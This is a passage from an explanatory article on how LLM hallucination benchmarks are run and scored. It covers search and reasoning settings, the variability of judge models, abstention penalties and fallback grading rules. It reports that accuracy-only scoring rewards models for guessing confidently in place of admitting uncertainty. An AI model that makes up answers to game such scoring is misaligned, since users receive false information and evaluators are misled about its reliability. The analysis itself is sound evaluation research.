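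Results on the research questions suggest why search helped Opus more. With search, both models cited far fewer bad references, with failure rates of 6% to 7%. But the cited source failed to support the claim in 52% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open from a link, whereas Opus cited more encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the gap. If so, comparing the models with search partly tests the search tools and which sources each model tends to cite.

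Fan and colleagues tested only two configurations with search, Opus and GPT-5.2, and Opus ranked first. They left out Gemini because their judge could not open the links it returned, and open models because those models' interfaces had no built-in search. Without search, Opus ranked third, behind two versions of GPT-5.2. Both companies have since released newer models, so the rates are of little use for judging which company leads now. The reversal is still good evidence that a ranking without search cannot replace one with search.

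### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning costs more and takes longer. On HalluHard's legal questions, without search, its effect differed greatly between the two models:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

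At high effort, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 19 points. With reasoning off, its rate is slightly above all three rates for Opus, but the differences are too small to separate the models. An evaluator could therefore report a large lead or a tie on the same questions, depending on the reasoning setting.

The main comparison used each model's default effort setting. The figures match those for GPT-5.2 at medium effort and Opus at high effort, so the defaults were apparently different levels. The comparison is fair for customers who never change the setting, but it understates what GPT-5.2 could do.

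More reasoning effort did not always help. GPT-5.2 did worse at medium effort than at low, although the 5-point difference could be due to chance after accounting for repeated citations. Fan and colleagues point out that models which reason more write longer answers with more claims, giving them more chances to hallucinate. Because the rate is a share of claims, this can explain a higher rate only if the extra claims are more likely to be hallucinated than the others. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average rate, 76.8% and 75.8%. The effect of extra reasoning also depended on the type of task. On Humanity's First Exam, it improved visual answers much less than text and symbolic ones.

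### Which settings to average over

The random draw of tokens, the batch size and the routing between experts change from one request to the next, and users of a hosted model can't control them, except sometimes by setting the temperature. Evaluators should average over this noise, but not over web access. Opus's rates of 60% without search and 30% with it average 45%, which describes neither version. Evaluators also shouldn't average over reasoning effort, which customers can choose and pay for. They should report a separate rate for each combination of model, effort and tools, and anyone who claims that one model hallucinates less than another should name the combinations they are comparing.

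If a chatbot runs at a fixed temperature, the evaluator should use that temperature and average over repeated runs. If developers can set the temperature, a general claim about the model should hold across the range they commonly use. Someone buying access to an open model can also choose the hosting company, but not the chip that handles a request. An updated model is a different product even if its name stays the same, so a ten-week average could combine two models.

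Reasoning settings are hard to match across companies, because one company's "high" may not involve the same amount of reasoning as another's. An evaluator can compare models at their defaults, at their maximum settings or at equal cost, and each comparison is useful to a different buyer. The 39-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 applies only to Carbon at "high" and Opus 5.5 at "max", both without search, so someone whose chatbot searches the web would need another test.

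## The judge model and its instructions

An evaluator can test how much the choice of judge matters by storing a model's answers, running a second judge on them and seeing which verdicts change. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and found that few verdicts changed when the judge compared short answers with a reference answer, but many more changed when it assessed longer texts or had to recognise an abstention.

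### Four kinds of judge

A trained detector is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise whether one text supports another. It receives a source document and a summary, or a single claim from the summary, and returns a score. Many of the older labelled examples come from models that predate ChatGPT, so a detector may miss the subtler hallucinations of newer models.

One kind of judge, used by AA-Omniscience, is a general language model that receives the question, the response and a reference answer. It needs no knowledge of coke to detect that 28.0 differs from 24.8. It can still reject a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form, and it will reject a true answer if the reference answer is wrong.

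Without a reference answer, a general model has to rely on its own knowledge or on a document. A judge whose stored knowledge wrongly puts coke's heating value at 28.0 would accept that figure and reject the correct one. A judge with a document can check each statement against the text, but it may miss a small unsupported detail in a fluent summary.

A judge that searches the web, like the one in HalluHard, can check claims that have no reference answer. But its verdict depends on which pages it can find and open, and because web pages change, the same judge may reach a different verdict a month later. For long answers, HalluLens avoids some of these problems by giving the judge passages from Wikipedia. An evaluator can then give a second judge the same passages.

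### Vectara's detector and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that develops hallucination detectors, has published a summarisation leaderboard since 2023, and by 2025 it covered more than 130 models. Each model summarises short articles (median length 217 words) using only the text supplied. A trained detector called HHEM then classifies each summary as containing a hallucination or not. The detector had 110 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in even a small chatbot.

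Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared the leaderboard's ranking with human judgment. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from supplied documents.) They used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with summaries by ten models. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations in all 750 summaries and sorted them into three categories:

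- An unwanted hallucination contradicts the article or has no support in it.
- A benign hallucination is absent from the article, but general knowledge supports it.
- A questionable hallucination is one that the annotators could not clearly classify.

If an article mentions the Eiffel Tower and the summary adds that it is in Paris, the addition is benign because it is unfaithful to the text but not a factual error. A lawyer reading a summary of a contract would probably want to know about such additions, while a newspaper reader might not mind them. By majority label, 396 of the summaries had an unwanted hallucination, 84 had only a benign one and 67 had a questionable one. Counting all three categories gives a hallucination rate of 73%, while counting only unwanted hallucinations gives 53%. The ranking of the ten models also depends on which categories count, even though the human labels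 stay the same.

With all three categories counted, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models in the opposite order to the annotators, a Kendall's τ of 0.29. A random ranking would reverse 22.5 pairs on average, and about one in seven random rankings would match the annotators at least as well as the leaderboard did.

FaithJudge, the alternative that Tamber and colleagues developed, inverted only 6 pairs (τ = 0.73). It gives a general model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the article, the new summary and other models' summaries of the same article, in which annotators have marked and labelled every hallucination. These examples show the judge where models tend to go wrong on that article.

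The gap is also large for individual summaries. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a judge catches and the share of clean summaries that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On FaithBench, without the benign and questionable cases, HHEM scored 52.6% when it read whole summaries and 66.7% when it checked one claim at a time. On whole summaries, o3-mini scored 63% or 69% without the annotated examples, depending on its prompt, and 84% with them. With the examples, it still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations.

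This comparison is a hard test for the detector because FaithBench consists of articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed about the summaries. On three other test sets, HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. The human ranking is also imprecise, because with 75 summaries per model the margin of error on each rate is about 10 points. Some of the 16 inversions probably involve models that the human labels cannot separate either. FaithJudge works only on articles that people have already annotated, so an evaluator can't apply it to new documents without having them annotated first.

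Nine of the paper's ten authors worked at Vectara, so the company was evaluating its own tools. This makes the poor result for HHEM more believable, since Vectara had little to gain from publishing it, but the good result for FaithJudge is more in need of an outside check.

Tamber and colleagues also had three models judge one another's responses with the FaithJudge method. The table shows how many of each model's 511 responses each judge labeled as hallucinated.

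| Model tested | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The hallucination rate of o3-mini is 6% with Gemini as judge and 18% with Llama. The ranking of the models hardly changes, except that the top two swap places under Gemini, where they are only two responses apart. A published rate can therefore depend heavily on how strict the judge is, but comparing models under the same judge is more reliable.

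### Running the same judge twice

Some verdicts change even when the judge, its instructions and the answers stay the same. Yorke measured this in the experiment in which GPT-4.1 compared the stored answers that GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini had given to 500 prompts. She ran each of the eight instruction setups twice and the default setup a third time. All 17 runs took place on one day, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed version of the judge.

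In each run, the judge compared every pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and gave a verdict on a five-point scale each time. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie. The default setup's three runs gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome from one of these runs to another.

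The totals stayed close because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Where a separate run had produced a tie, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where it had produced a clear winner.

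A change in instructions should therefore alter more outcomes than a rerun does before anyone blames the instructions. Yorke subtracted the average rerun disagreement of the two setups from the share of outcomes that differed between them:

excess = share changed between A and B − (share changed on rerunning A + share changed on rerunning B) / 2

For the setup that asks for a verdict without any reasoning, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points.

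| Change from the default setup | Change in total score | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Return only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The accuracy-first instructions tell the judge to put correct claims, code and calculations ahead of helpfulness. They changed more than a quarter of the outcomes, but a rerun alone would produce about three quarters as many changes. The interval for the change in the total includes zero, so evaluators who disagreed about these criteria would publish almost the same score.

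Asking the judge only for its verdict raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. It also made the judge far more repeatable, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. This doesn't show that the judge got better, because Yorke had almost no known correct verdicts to compare with, and a judge that calls a tie whenever the answers are close may repeat the same wrong verdicts.

Replacing the judge had a similar effect to changing its instructions. In single runs from May 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same total as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on 38% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from GPT-4.1 on 35% of prompts and lowered the total by 4 points. A repeat of the default setup three months later gave a different outcome from the May run on about 19% of prompts.

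Even a one-point shift in the total can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke scored the three default runs by the benchmark's own method and compared them with its published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

The 21.2% comes from a preference benchmark, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, so it is not an estimate for hallucination verdicts. Yorke also chose two models with nearly equal scores, which made close calls more common. Deciding whether 28.0 matches 24.8 is rarely a close call. The result is more relevant to open-ended hallucination tests, such as deciding whether a long summary goes beyond its source, where the judge also has to weigh borderline cases without a reference answer.

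### Grading against a short reference answer

Verdicts are much steadier when the judge has a short reference answer. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compared five research agents on 150 difficult search questions. Their stored answers were graded with GPT-5.6 Luna and again with GPT-5.6 Terra. One of the 750 verdicts changed, and the leading agent's lead grew from 24 questions to 25. This agreement is close to a best case, because both judges come from OpenAI and each verdict was the majority of three gradings.

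Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, used judges from different companies. Their benchmark has 423 search questions in 13 languages, each with one short answer. Each tested model first graded its own responses, and three other judges then graded the same 3,384 responses:

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts changed | Correct to incorrect | Incorrect to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
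| The tested model itself | 21.4% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.9% | 0.7% | 3 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 1.2% | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.6% | 1.2% | 34 | 7 |

These percentages make the judging look more reliable than it is, because almost four fifths of the responses were wrong and a wrong name or number is usually easy to reject. Of the 723 responses that the first judges accepted, Kimi K2 Thinking rejected 34, or 4.7%. Aji and colleagues conclude that rankings are robust to the choice of judge. Their pooled figures make this likely for models whose scores are several points apart, but don't show it for each model.

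A reference answer changes the judge's task from checking a fact to comparing two answers. Judge models differ in how accurately they can answer questions about coke, bank accounts or Thai geography, but nearly all can determine whether two short answers mean the same thing. Because the judges only compare answers with the reference, their agreement is no evidence that the reference is correct. If the reference value for coke were wrong, the judges would all mark the true value as incorrect.

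Judges can disagree about whether a response is correct even when they have a reference answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs on the same 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The designs combined ten models, three levels of detail in the instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. All 60 agreed on 429 responses, and fewer than 90% of them agreed on another 47. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%. This is probably a little high, because when at least 90% of the judges agreed, their verdict was taken as the correct label.

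Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong response. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

Suppose two judges each make 21 errors on 600 responses (3.5%), but the second judge's leniency is 56 points lower. The second judge then wrongly accepts about 12 fewer responses and wrongly rejects about 12 more, so the tested model's measured accuracy is about 4 points lower. The ranking changes only if a stricter judge lowers some models' scores more than others', for example because those models hedge their answers.

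### Wrong answers and abstentions

The judges in *PANINI-DR* and *HyperBrowseComp* could only mark a response correct or incorrect, and abstentions counted as incorrect. A hallucination benchmark also has to separate wrong answers from abstentions. Results from changing the judge on HalluLens suggest that judges agree much less on that distinction than on whether an answer is correct.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested uncertainty estimators on three HalluLens tasks. These are formulas that estimate how unsure a model is, for example from the probabilities of its tokens or from how much its repeated answers differ. A good estimator gives higher values to hallucinated responses. The researchers ranked the estimators using labels from one judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, then ranked them again using labels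 from another, Qwen2.5 72B. The responses came from three older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2.

The two judges ranked the estimators similarly, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.995 across the nine combinations of task and model. But they could label many individual responses differently. In the task with long answers, they disagreed about 28% of Mistral's responses, even though they checked identical claims against identical Wikipedia passages.

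Agnimo and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to both judges putting the responses in a similar order of quality. This fits the two Llama models, where the judges' quality scores had correlations of about 0.93, but not Mistral, where the correlation was only 0.43. Mistral's ranking is more likely stable because each estimator's rank depends on about 2,000 responses, so many of the disagreements between the judges cancel out, as they did in Yorke's totals.

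A stable ranking of estimators says little about whether a ranking of models would hold. The results for short factual questions, where both judges had reference answers, allow a direct check. Each model answered 2,000 questions:

| Model | Judge | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 | 130 | 1,637 | 233 |
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 | 155 | 1,334 | 511 |
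| Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 | 251 | 1,672 | 77 |
| Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 | 275 | 1,443 | 282 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 | 269 | 1,686 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 | 274 | 1,596 | 130 |

The two judges' counts of correct answers differed by at most 1.3% of the questions, but the judges differed much more over the rest. For every model, Qwen2.5 put more than twice as many responses in the last column as the other judge did. The share of all questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong therefore falls from 82% to 67% with Qwen2.5 as the judge.

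The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Under the Llama judge, Llama 2 13B's rate of wrong answers across all questions is 0.7 percentage points lower than Mistral 7B's, which is well within the margin of error. Under the Qwen judge, it is almost 8 points lower, far more than the margin of error. Only the Qwen judge's results therefore support the claim that Llama 2 13B hallucinates less. If the analyst instead divides wrong answers by the number of questions each model attempted, Mistral's rate is 0.7 points lower under one judge and 1.4 points higher under the other, and both differences are within their margins of error.

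The roughly 99% agreement in the search benchmarks therefore applies to accuracy and may not extend to hallucination rates. Carbon's 11% depends on how the judge separated wrong answers from partial answers and abstentions. Current models may be easier to grade than Llama 2, especially when the prompt encourages them to say plainly that they don't know, but an evaluator would have to try a different judge to find out. Nobody has checked either of the HalluLens judges against human labels in this setting, so it is unclear which one recognised abstentions correctly.

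### Temperature, rating scales and bias

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a hosted judge repeatable, and the same is true of a hosted model under test. Yorke cites a September 2026 study by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari, who ran four judges ten times each at a temperature of zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls, and the main judge's ranking stayed the same. Yorke's label-only setups fall within that range, but her setups with reasoning are well above it, probably because a judge that reasons writes much more text. She also cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, in which open models run on the researchers' own machines gave identical verdicts at a temperature of zero but varied substantially at higher temperatures.

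The rating scale matters when the judge gives a number instead of a category. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how toxic or how positive sentences were and compared their ratings with human annotators' ratings. They used four scales and converted all ratings to a 1–7 range. The average judge deviated from the human mean by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity too high, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. A benchmark that turns a numerical faithfulness score into a hallucination rate could have the same problem, because a small shift in scores can move many responses across the cut-off.

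Advice on prompting a judge may not transfer between models. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) found that translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32.

Judges that compare two answers often favour an answer because of its position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of the answers and found that the smallest of their eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts. The judges from the developer MiniMax were more accurate but still changed 12% to 15%. Adding harmless padding to an answer also swayed the judges, especially the weaker ones. Position bias seldom affects hallucination benchmarks, because most grade one response at a time. Length bias is harder to rule out when the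 responses are long.

Evaluators also worry that a judge will favour its own answers or those of related models. 2026 evidence from *HyperBrowseComp* suggests that this happens little when judges have reference answers. If the tested models had graded their own answers too generously, all three outside judges should have found lower accuracy. Two did, by less than a point, and the third found slightly higher accuracy. In Vectara's three-way test, where the judges had annotated examples but no reference answers, no model ranked itself higher than the other two judges ranked it. On HalluLens, the Llama judge was stricter than Qwen2.5 with all three models, and the difference was largest for the two Llama models. These tests are small, and none rules out favouritism in open-ended judging.

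Using a panel of judges is a common way to reduce errors, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled a small Qwen model one, three and five times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its errors. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, a vote among three models beat the best single judge on some of their test sets, but on FaithBench's clear cases a vote among four models scored 80%, below the 84% of o3-mini alone.

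Checking a sample of verdicts by hand tests a judge more directly, but it is rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text generation research which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

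## Scoring rules for wrong answers, abstentions and unclear answers

Once the judge has returned its verdicts, the analyst has to turn them into a rate or a score. Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, i the share it answers incorrectly, p the share it answers partially correctly, and a the share on which it abstains. The four shares add up to 1. Analysts combine them in several ways:

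| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c | How often the model gives the right answer |
| Errors per question | i | How often a user receives a false answer |
| Errors per answer | i/(c + i) | How often a definite answer is false |
| Errors per missed question | i/(p + i + a) | How often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one |
| Net score | 100(c − i) | How far right answers outnumber wrong ones |

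Authors use "hallucination rate" for different measures. Artificial Analysis divides a model's errors by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide them by the total number of questions. The two rates can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model tested so far, yet it received a rate of 91% on the first measure because it made up an answer in 91% of the cases where it didn't know the right one. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that this did not mean 91% of all its answers were false.

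### Four models from November 2025

In the paper by Jackson and colleagues that introduced AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5 (at its "high" setting) and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These models are long out of date, but their figures show how much the formulas' results can differ.

The four shares add up to 1, so p + i + a equals 1 − c, and multiplying the hallucination rate by 1 − c gives i. For Grok 4, i is 0.64 × 61%, or 39%. For Claude 4.1 Opus, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8 (which they called the Omniscience Index), so i is 36 − 4.8, or about 31%.

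| Model | Accuracy | Errors per question | Errors per answer | Errors per missed question | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | about −6 |

Of the four models, Haiku has the lowest rate of errors per question and per missed question, but the highest rate per answer, with more than half of its answers wrong. Its rate per answer is clearly worse than Opus's, but the 2-point gap between it and GPT-5 is within the margin of error of about 2.4 points. An advertiser could truthfully have called Haiku the least likely of the four to hallucinate by using either of the first two measures.

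Haiku's results diverge because it gave a definite right or wrong answer to only 38% of the questions, compared with 67% for Opus. A model that seldom answers has few chances to be wrong, even if its answers are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest share of questions any model attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The 42% is almost certainly Haiku's, which would mean it gave partial answers to about 4% of the questions. Counting those as errors would raise Haiku's rate per missed question from 26% to 31%.

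A model that always abstained would score 0% on errors per question and errors per missed question, and its net score of 0 would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested. Errors per answer can't be calculated for such a model, but a model that answered one question correctly and abstained on the rest would score a perfect 0%.

Errors per missed question can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right and 10% wrong, and declines the other 40%. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. A new version correctly answers half of the questions the old one declined, so it gets 70% right and still gets 10% wrong. Its published hallucination rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, although users receive no more false answers than before.

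### The same calculation for current models

Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% on the current Artificial Analysis page, which together imply an accuracy of about 65% and wrong answers on about 17% of questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. The figures for Google's two models were calculated in the same way.

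| Model | Accuracy | Errors per question | Errors per answer | Errors per missed question | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |

Here all three error rates rank the models in the same order, so the headline that Carbon is the least likely to hallucinate is also wrong when measured by errors per answer. Haiku was a special case because it often abstained and answered few questions correctly. Argon also abstains often, but it answers almost half of the questions correctly.

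Ranking the models by accuracy exactly reverses the order. The most accurate model has also differed from the best on hallucination in earlier versions of the benchmark. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first on accuracy and Claude models best on hallucination. On a later version of its page, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate.

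The size of the gap between two models depends heavily on the formula, even when their order does not. Opus 5.5's rate is about 4 times Carbon's on errors per question and about 4.5 times on errors per missed question, but the gap is 13 percentage points on the first measure and 39 on the second. Comparisons over time can mislead more. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Opus 5.5 a year later, errors per question fell from 31% to 17% and accuracy rose from 36% to 65%, but errors per missed question went from 49% to 50%, which on its own would suggest no progress. A model that knows more misses fewer questions, and those it still misses are probably the hardest. The question sets differ, so this comparison is rough, but the current set is the harder one for most models.

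### The penalty at which two models change places

The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer. If an analyst deducts L points instead, the score is

score = c − L × i

and models A and B score the same when

L = (c_A − c_B)/(i_A − i_B)

If one model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it wins at every penalty. Otherwise the more knowledgeable but more careless model wins below this value of L, and the more cautious one wins above it. For Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku,

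L = (36 − 16)/(31.2 − 21.8) = 2.1

Opus is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does up to about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, and Haiku is better for someone who thinks it does more. Because the published figures are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4 times.

However, Opus and Haiku both score about −31 at a penalty of 2.1, while a model that never answered would score 0. Haiku beats Opus only at penalties above 2.1, where a user would have done better to ask neither. Opus scores below zero once the penalty passes 1.15, and the other three models do so at lower penalties. The questions were chosen to be hard, and Haiku's tendency to abstain may have been more valuable on easier ones.

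Among the current models, the penalty changes which one leads, even at levels where all of them are still useful. At a penalty of just under 0.6, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Carbon would all score about 55. Fable leads at lower penalties, and Carbon leads at higher ones until the penalty reaches about 4, where Argon catches up and both score about 40. Because of rounding, this tie could fall anywhere between 3 and 5.

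Carbon's 6-point lead on net score therefore depends on the full-point penalty. With the half-point deduction that Jackson and colleagues mention, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would each score about 57 and Carbon about 56, too close to rank. Among the 2025 models, the same change would have moved Haiku from third place to last.

### Confidence thresholds and the reward for guessing

A penalty for wrong answers implies a level of confidence at which guessing becomes worthwhile. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − L(1 − q) points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering pays when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Rearranging gives the form that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*:

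L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering when the model is more than 50% sure, a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75% sure, and a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% sure. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) Opus and Haiku swap order at a penalty of 2.1, which corresponds to a threshold of 68%, and Carbon and Argon swap at a penalty of 4, which corresponds to 80%.

Accuracy is the case where L is zero. A wrong answer then scores the same as an abstention, so a model should guess however unsure it is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist, because developers choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine marked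 answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstentions. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" would probably get the lower score.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects a method of reducing hallucination. A model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, checked whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The researchers did not mention a scoring rule in the prompt.

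| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net score before | Net score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised net score for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The scoring rule also affects how the models compare with each other. Before the check, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on accuracy but about level with them on net score.

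Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt asked both for their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini, the older model, had led on accuracy because it answered more questions.

The mathematical argument is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can discourage a useful fix. Neither paper measures how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the way benchmarks are scored. Argon's 4% suggests that a company can train a model to abstain even while accuracy remains a headline figure.

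### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in each question. A model told that a wrong answer loses 9 points can then abstain more often than one told that it loses nothing. In their 2026 test, the four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

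An increase in abstentions doesn't prove that a model is following the rule, as Moon (2026) shows in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. One set of prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Another added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the models' average abstention rates.

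| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the abstention rate by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but the rate changed by less than a point with the line and fell by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the rate was already above 90% and had little room to rise, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions.

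Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, models were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst model was inconsistent on 40%. The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention rates ranged from 10% to 35% depending on the wording, and asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

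The models also abstained on questions where they could have gained points by answering. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used graded answers to convert its response into a probability, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the questions. The method was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When it was calibrated on one set and tested on another, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

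These results come from models much weaker than those on current leaderboards, and the frontier models in the 2026 test at least changed their behavior in the right direction. Still, the results show that an evaluator who adds a penalty to the prompt should test several values. If the abstention rate is the same at 0.5 and 0.9, the model is responding to the invitation to abstain rather than to the value.

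Calculating scores from stored answers at several penalties, as in the comparison of Carbon, Fable and Argon, avoids this problem. It shows which model's usual behaviour suits a given penalty for errors, whereas telling the model the penalty tests whether it can adapt. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so testing usual behaviour is closer to ordinary use.

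### Answers that the grader cannot read

All these formulas assume that every response has a clear verdict, but a model may ramble, hedge, reach its length limit or return nothing. The grading software needs a rule for such cases.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) audits these fallback rules in eight benchmarks that ask multiple-choice questions about images. In one example, a model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an industrial part was defective, but it replied that the object was a nail. The official grader of MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark, picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response. It picked "Yes" and marked the response correct.

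Two other benchmarks also choose the closest option. Another two choose one at random, and one always records "yes". A seventh uses a language model to extract the answer and then picks the closest option, and the last marks an unreadable response wrong. None of the papers that introduced these benchmarks reports how much the fallback contributes to the scores.

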